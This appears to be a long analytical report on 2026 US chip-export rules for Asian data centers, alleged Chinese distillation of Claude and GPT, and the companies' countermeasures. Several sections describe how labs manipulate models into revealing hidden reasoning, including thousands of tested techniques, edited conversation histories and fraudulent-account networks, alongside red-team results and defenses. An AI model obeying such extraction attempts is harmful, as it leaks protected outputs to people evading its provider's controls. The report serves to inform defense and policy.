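BIS also has to enforce all this in other countries, where it can't enter a data center and check who is using the chips. It has instead threatened governments that tolerate evasion with penalties including restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. It could also put individual companies on the Entity List. DayOne quickly dropped Speedmatrix after the November blacklisting, which suggests that the threat of being listed works on large, established firms. It will do less to deter a small operator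 that already has its chips and doesn't expect to buy more.

### The case for the rule and its critics

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The United States bans sales of its best chips to Chinese companies because they could use the computing power for purposes such as developing weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. The argument is that if this ban makes sense, exempting remote use is hard to justify, because a model trained in Johor, Malaysia, is as useful in Beijing as one trained there.

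The rule is broader than that argument, though, because BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models. A Chinese cloud company that rents GPUs in Jakarta to run chatbots for Indonesian businesses could exceed the threshold without training anything. Morrison Foerster says parts of the rule were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries.

The choice of the five countries is also open to criticism. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country account of its evidence. BIS also does not show how much diversion the new licenses would prevent, compared with better enforcement of the old rules. The Megaspeed case gives public grounds for concern about Malaysia and Singapore, and the company or its partners had projects or affiliates in Indonesia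 and Thailand. Nothing reported about the case explains why Brazil is on the list.

This criticism is strong because the five-country requirement affects companies that have no Chinese customers, while the customer-based requirement would already cover large rentals to Chinese labs in those countries. The additional licenses are useful mainly against smuggling, where the buyer lies about the final destination, and their effectiveness depends on the quality of the checks. BIS will have to process applications from ordinary Malaysian and Brazilian companies with the same staff it needs to investigate suspicious ones.

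### The first effects on data centers

Nvidia began limiting the rental trade before the rule came out. In early November it required cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China, and foreign cloud providers scrambled to respond, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, another Blackwell chip, had meanwhile surged to $2.8 million.

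Within three weeks, some companies that sell Nvidia chips had told neoclouds that they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report that Stan relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). This was stricter than Nvidia's earlier policy, which had allowed almost half of a partner's revenue to come from China, and stricter than the rule itself, which allows rentals below about 760 H100s.

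Sellers can't easily monitor how many GPUs each customer of a distant data center uses, or who owns those customers, so demanding that the data center have no Chinese customers is much simpler. If this practice spreads, the law's exact threshold will matter less, and Chinese labs may struggle to rent even the small numbers of GPUs the law allows.

The data centers have chips to rent out. On November 25, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that rental prices for B300s were falling. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US". Prices might have fallen for other reasons, such as new supply, but the search for American customers suggests that operators expect to lose Chinese ones. American labs could therefore end up with some of the computing power that their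 Chinese competitors lose.

Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% on November 17, the day after BIS filed the rule, according to a report by The Edge Malaysia cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

Malaysia has a lot at stake. Mustaffa reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that in the first nine months of 2026 it approved data-center and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35% of all the investment it approved. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. Projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money, while industry sources expected data centers with a broader range of customers to do better. Many also serve social media and online shopping companies,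 some of whose work may fall under the recommender exception.

The most pessimistic estimate in Mustaffa's article comes from an unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-center project. He said that up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He explained that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, about half of it for Chinese clients. His estimate therefore seems to assume that nearly all of those clients will leave and nobody will replace them. Some of this capacity was speculative from the start. He said operators sometimes signed for more power than they might need, because locking in the price could be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

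### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's government has mostly chosen to cooperate. On November 12, before BIS published the rule, the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply with the American restrictions. He also planned to ask Washington how the licenses would work and how the rule applied to data centers that serve third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia would then inform all 117 approved data-center projects of the requirements.

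Johari was less accommodating about the accusations behind the rule. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centers had re-exported chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, and asked for shipping documents.

Malaysia moved faster after the US blacklisted Megaspeed. Its government was soon preparing an advisory for data-center operators, as Tan reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The trade ministry then had the investment agency tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven listed entities. This gave the US blacklist practical force in Malaysia that BIS could not have given it alone.

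Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on December 1. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on where US companies export the chips they make in the country. It would not agree to bar Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar also expressed concern about the new restrictions on data centers, but he did not say that Malaysia would protect Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in Johor.

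## How distillation works and what Chinese labs are accused of

A lab that has rented enough GPUs still needs worked answers for post-training. Few people write down how they found a hard proof or fixed a large program, but the best American models produce that kind of text on request.

### From prompts to training data

To distill a model, a developer chooses prompts for the abilities it wants, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

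The choice of prompts matters because the student mostly improves on the kinds of tasks it has seen. A lab can have a model write the prompts or use prompts from real customers. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi fed its own users' conversations and coding sessions to Claude and kept the responses. Most of this began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. A lab can also buy finished transcripts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought conversations with Claude from intermediaries that had recorded them.

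Filtering is easy when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. Otherwise the lab needs a judge, which can be another model. Z.ai used Claude for much of this work. Anthropic attributed to Z.ai more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June 2026, most of which cleaned up material Z.ai had already extracted.

In the last step, supervised fine-tuning, the training software gives the student each prompt and adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of the teacher's answer more probable.

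### Copying probabilities and copying text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and they assumed that the developer had full access to the teacher. A language model does not directly choose its next token. It first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. With full access, the student can learn all of these probabilities. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is then at each position

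L = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. The 2015 paper also flattened both sets of probabilities during training, so that the teacher's less likely choices had more influence.

A commercial service sells text, at most with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The student then sees only the token y that the teacher actually wrote, and the loss becomes

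L = −log q(y)

Suppose the teacher gives three next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A student with full access gets all three numbers from one example, while a student trained on text gets only one word and needs many similar examples to estimate the proportions. Averaged over enough unfiltered answers, the two training losses differ only by an amount the student cannot change, so both push it toward the same result.

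Alibaba measured a related difference with its own models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A student with 8 billion parameters, already trained on a teacher's text, scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training favors the attempts that succeed, raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Training the student instead to match a larger Qwen model's probabilities on the student's own attempts raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Alibaba could use this second method because it owned the teacher, but no Chinese lab can use it with Claude or GPT.

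The researcher Nathan Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data" for what language-model developers now call distillation, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

### Why labs want reasoning traces

The reasoning trace for a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, including failed attempts and restarts, even though the answer may be a single number. A student model trained on the trace can imitate the method instead of having to find it from the answer alone. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full traces from users partly for this reason, so a lab that wants them has to trick the model into writing them out. Anthropic describes one lab that tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked.

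Records of models working as agents are valuable in much the same way. An agent opens files, runs commands, reads error messages and corrects itself. A complete record shows how to recover from mistakes over a long task, and the outcome is often easy to check.

A teacher can also grade the student's answers instead of writing its own. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics in this way. This grading makes reinforcement learning possible on tasks that no program can score. It also gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's text.

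### What distillation saves

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains one of the clearest comparisons between distillation and training without a teacher. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with its own reasoning model, R1. The model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, which took more compute and scored 47.0%.

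Distillation can work with far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it generate more reasoning before answering. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

The Qwen model already knew a great deal of mathematics, which a thousand examples would be too few to teach. The traces mainly taught it to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions. Both experiments also used small student models and problems with checkable answers. Kimi K3 is far larger and was already close to its supposed teachers, so it probably had less to gain from each example. The experiments show that distillation works, but they can't be used to estimate how many months it saves a company like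 Moonshot.

The savings in money are easier to estimate. A million reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, which would cost $250,000 at the July price of Anthropic's Fable, $50 per million tokens. Paying experts to write a million solutions, even at $50 per solution, would cost $50 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies cut the price further by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

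Distillation also moves some of the computing to the United States, which is part of its appeal to a lab short of GPUs. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale extraction requires access to advanced chips, so export controls limit it. That is true of the training, but the teacher model generates its answers on chips the American company uses.

### What it cannot supply

Distillation does not replace pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic's largest accusation concerns 151 million exchanges, which at 1,000 tokens each would equal about 1% of V3's pretraining tokens. The DeepSeek-R1 paper concludes that going beyond AI's current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

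A teacher's answers don't contain its architecture or the software that runs it efficiently either. A May 2026 article from Fudan University makes this point in defense of the Chinese labs and cites DeepSeek's designs for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. It also lists mixture-of-experts designs, though these are older than DeepSeek. The argument is sound, but it covers only the parts of model development that distillation was never meant to replace. The article also concedes that American measures could suddenly raise costs late in training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data. Reuters' sources reported similar problems in November.

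According to Anthropic, distillation does not transfer the teacher's safeguards to the student. Its researchers also found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If general reasoning transfers this broadly, a campaign aimed at programming could also improve a student on many other tasks.

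### The first accusations

American complaints date to at least January 2025, when White House adviser David Sacks accused DeepSeek of learning from OpenAI's models, as Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In early 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security.

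Anthropic said on February 23 that three labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic said the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fit its published product plans. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these claims without Anthropic's logs. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese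 AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

In a White House memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

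### Anthropic's figures of September 2026

On September 10, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It gave totals for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
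| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor way to rank the labs because Anthropic counted their requests over periods of very different lengths. During those periods, DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day as Moonshot, and Z.ai sent nearly as many per day as Moonshot.

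Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown quickly. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day until June 5 and at least 2.2 million a day over the next eight weeks. Or Anthropic may have later traced more of the existing traffic to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation, according to a Reuters report carried by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

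An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. Moonshot's total may include ordinary customer requests. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded Kimi users' requests to Claude and showed the users Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools.

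Relaying gave the labs realistic prompts and may also have saved them computing power, since Claude answered in place of their own models. It was a strange risk for a Chinese company, because it could send sensitive Chinese data to an American one. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, thinking they were using Kimi. If the account is right, Moonshot passed the data to Anthropic.

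Anthropic's evidence against the two remaining labs is less direct. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic and OpenAI models but not to Chinese ones, and infers that the purpose was to collect conversations. That is plausible, though reselling Claude in China could also be profitable. The case against SenseTime rests on the transcripts it bought.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it has published the number of accounts, dates and methods in far more detail than a general complaint would need.

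### The advisory of September 8

Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI had named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in their joint advisory. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. Stan reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

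Some of the agencies' claims are inconsistent. They allege that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, even though it is an open-weight model.

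The advisory also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's paper had said that the figure covered only the official training of V3, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore not the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

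The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence of how much the labs wanted the data, but much weaker evidence of how much the data improved their models. Measuring that improvement would require comparing a model trained with the data to one trained without it.

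### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and tied part of it to people associated with Moonshot. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into stored conversations. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts before OpenAI cut off access.

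That is only about four requests per account, and the total is far smaller than the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic tied to Moonshot. The s1 experiment showed that a thousand good examples can improve a model, but a campaign this small looks more like a test or an effort that OpenAI stopped early.

OpenAI first saw the activity in the first week of July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Data from this campaign can therefore hardly have contributed much to K3, though Moonshot could have used it for later models. OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the campaign to Moonshot, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

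### The Chinese replies

China's government has denied the accusations and defended distillation. In July the Commerce Ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance.

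China's Ministry of Commerce made its most concrete argument in July, when it pointed out that Chinese models come out very close in time to the leading American ones and are already ahead in certain capabilities. A gap of only weeks seems to leave little time for copying, but a lab can pretrain for months and add the distilled data near the end. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within a day. A distilled model can also lead in some abilities, because a student can learn from several teachers and then improve through its own reinforcement learning.

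Moonshot defends itself by attributing Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture, but the accusations could also be true. A better architecture makes pretraining more effective, and distilled data helps after pretraining, so Moonshot could have benefited from both.

Reuters reported more candid views on November 17. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more believable because the two people acknowledged that the labs distill, which the Commerce Ministry denies, and because it fits the experiments, in which distillation greatly improved models that were already capable.

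Fudan University accuses the Americans of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the early chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna on output from OpenAI's models. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor admitted that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor is the weaker example because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer precedents, though they were small research projects and nobody accused their makers of using thousands of fake accounts.

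### The legal position

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and Kratsios also recognizes legitimate uses in his memo. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers, through their terms of service, from using model output to build competing models. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the labs it names were breaking its rules just by using Claude.

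Breaking terms of service is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit, and an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in Beijing. Copyright is not much help, because US law requires a human author and text that a model wrote by itself probably has no protection. American labs may have a better claim that their models' hidden reasoning is a trade secret. US law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, but not to obtain it through misrepresentation, so the fake accounts could matter more in court than the distillation. According to Fudan University, courts have not yet set a clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

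The methods of access are easier to prosecute. Anthropic says that the proxy services labs use to reach Claude rely on false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. Such fraud is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers, but to convict a lab, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew how its supplier got access.

Congress has considered a more specific law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, 2026, along with several bills on chip exports.

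## How OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill

The law offered OpenAI and Anthropic little protection, so they changed how they sell their models. The biggest changes came between late August and mid-November 2026. Most of them protect reasoning traces, since ordinary answers have to stay visible to paying customers.

### Who may buy access

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese labs used resellers and fake accounts to get access. In February Anthropic tightened its identity checks for educational users, security researchers and startups, the three groups that fake accounts most often imitated. Real users in these groups must also pass the stricter checks.

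Since November 20, OpenAI has required anyone who sells direct access to its models to get its approval in advance, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. A company that only builds an OpenAI model into its own app does not need approval.

OpenAI's new usage policies also bar customers from using its models to write training data, grade or rank answers, or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. That would cover the kind of data cleaning for which Z.ai used Claude. A new contract term has little effect on a lab that already uses false identities, but a legitimate reseller could lose its business if it doesn't check its customers.

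### Finding coordinated accounts

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Detection therefore depends on recognizing which accounts are linked. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

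When a company finds such a group, it can close all the accounts at once. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, far more than before the summer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands. Anthropic also gradually lowers suspicious customers' usage limits and charges for some malicious requests that return nothing useful.

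Slowing a distillation campaign helps even if the company can't stop it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect. But accounts are easy to replace. One reseller network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The US agencies say that Chinese labs' systems automatically switch to another route when a company blocks one. OpenAI's growing number of bans could reflect more fake accounts rather than better detection.

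Stricter detection inconveniences legitimate users. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American companies' efforts against misuse had had "mixed success" and that the companies had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

A lab that spreads its distillation requests across several companies may look unremarkable to each of them, so developers can see more of a campaign if they share information. In early April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Fudan University, citing the report, notes that this role was not part of the Forum's stated agenda. Sharing warnings does not oblige members to adopt each other's defenses, though, and Google's models later became a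 popular substitute for Claude and GPT.

### How much hiding the reasoning helps

OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on November 20, reports an experiment that tested whether this hinders distillation. The teacher, a model in the class of OpenAI's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and one on the full traces. Both copies also received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

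The table gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests, as 日本時事新聞 reports them. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers. The reasoning limit is how much output the student could use, in weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest setting | 13.9% | 20.3% |
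| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest setting | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

When the models could reason at length, the student trained only on summaries reached 73% of the score of the student trained on reasoning traces on ExploitBench, and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Hiding the traces therefore makes distillation less effective but does not come close to preventing it. When the models had to reason briefly, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the other had learned to write traces that were too long for the limit.

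Reinforcement learning also made up for some of the missing data on SEC-bench Pro, where it reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 7.8, but on ExploitBench the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. The experiment used one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI says it will test others. It didn't include a third copy of the model trained without a teacher, so it can't show how much either student gained from distillation overall.

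### Stopping attempts to extract it

A summary protects a model's reasoning only if users can't get the model to reveal the full version. OpenAI trains its models on attacks that worked in the past, so that they recognize and refuse such requests. Separate models, called classifiers, check inputs, outputs, and the instructions a model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer.

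OpenAI tested these defenses by having six AI models attack them and adapt to the responses they got. The attacking models had only the information an outside customer could have. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17. The success rate for extracting reasoning about the current question fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

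An attacker would thus need about 500 attempts per success on average instead of two, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice. But a lab can try thousands of techniques and build a campaign on the few that work, as one lab did with Claude. The defense then depends on how quickly OpenAI finds and blocks those techniques.

In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. A trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so without it the agent can run longer before anyone notices. Outside safety researchers have the same problem, since a summary may leave out the step they are looking for. This is a good argument against hiding reasoning in general, but a weaker one against the November changes, because OpenAI was already showing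 customers only summaries.

### Preserved thinking and the separation of models

Developers connect their programs to Claude through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Claude does not retain earlier requests, so the program sends back the whole conversation each time. That includes Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, which Claude can read but the developer can't. Until recently, developers could edit the rest of the conversation, and distillers did so to get Claude to reveal its reasoning.

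Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how the company closed this route. The API now checks that the messages, tools and standing instructions before a piece of reasoning are the same ones Claude had when it produced that reasoning. If they aren't, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead, so that Claude answers without it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

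On most of these models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If Anthropic closes a distiller's account, the distiller can't simply continue its saved conversations from an unlinked one.

Both companies also stop older or weaker models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Otherwise, a distiller could avoid the best model's defenses by targeting whichever model was easiest to fool. OpenAI added this restriction in GPT-6.2, which also discards reasoning if someone has changed an earlier part of the conversation.

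These changes are harder on developers than on people who use the companies' own apps, which handle the reasoning automatically. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting down the results that tools return. If this now discards the reasoning, the model has to redo it, which takes longer and costs more, and the answers may be worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools that shorten conversations without this loss, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Developers pay less to process a conversation they leave unchanged, because the API can reuse earlier work.

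### Answers that make poor training data

A company can also answer a suspected distiller but make the answer less useful for training. The US agencies recommended this in September, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly began giving worse answers to suspicious requests that month.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this without making the answer worse for its reader. The owner can't know which student a distiller will train, so the method uses another model as a stand-in. For each possible next token v, it estimates the damage d(v) that training on the token would do to the stand-in. In simplified form, the teacher then chooses tokens in proportion to

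p(v) × exp[λ × d(v)]

where p(v) is the token's original probability and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose two words would serve the reader equally well, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λ × d(v) is 0 for the first word and 1 for the second, their weights become 0.60 and 0.40 × 2.72 = 1.09. The teacher now picks the second word 64% of the time. One such choice does no harm, but a long trace contains thousands of them.

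In experiments, the altered traces were significantly less effective for distillation, while the teacher stayed useful. A larger λ protects the teacher more but makes its text differ more from its normal output. The method depends on the real student responding to the traces much as the stand-in does.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to change the teacher model's reasoning trace after it is written. One method is to instruct a language model to rewrite the trace so that a student model learns less from it. Rewriting can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student picks up in training and that the teacher's owner can later test for.

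A watermark could provide the evidence missing from the dispute between the US and China, though it doesn't stop distillation. Finding one in Kimi or GLM would show that the lab had trained on the data, whereas counts of exchanges show only that it collected the data. Outside experts could repeat the test because anyone can download those models. Mixing text from many teacher models would probably weaken the pattern, and a watermark still wouldn't show how much the data had helped.

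Honest customers who are mistakenly given subtly altered, worse answers may never find out, whereas a customer whose request Anthropic blocks by mistake knows about it and can complain. Altered answers may also work less well against large labs than against careless ones. According to the US agencies, Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking whether the answers they collect have been tampered with.

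### Evidence from actual use

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, cites early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same estimate in another form, quoting the company as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens.

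The estimate can include only distillation that Anthropic detects, so the real reduction is smaller if some labs have learned to look like ordinary customers. The estimate also covers only reasoning extracted through Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞, and labs have also reached Claude through other companies' clouds. Still, even a 90% reduction would be serious for a lab that needs fresh examples for every new model.

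Anthropic says its detection system wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If the errors are spread evenly, a developer who sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 blocked, and might have to pay for some of those. Zhou adds that Anthropic acknowledged losing revenue and spending heavily on engineering. That makes its claim a little more credible, since a company would be unlikely to accept such costs for defenses it thought were useless.

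The best outside evidence comes from people who told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai. Moonshot had not missed a release, so its employees had less reason to blame American restrictions than those of a late or struggling lab. The statements also fit reports that Chinese developers were looking for other models to distill, which would be unlikely if Claude and GPT were still easy to distill.

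The timing suggests that Anthropic's measures and both companies' account bans did more to hinder distillation early on than OpenAI's new API. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only nine days before the Reuters report. Until then, OpenAI's flagship was the model that revealed its earlier reasoning in more than half of the company's own test attacks.

### Success or displacement

When Anthropic announced its defenses in October, it warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other American companies adopted similar ones. Six weeks later, Constantin and others relayed a report that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models.

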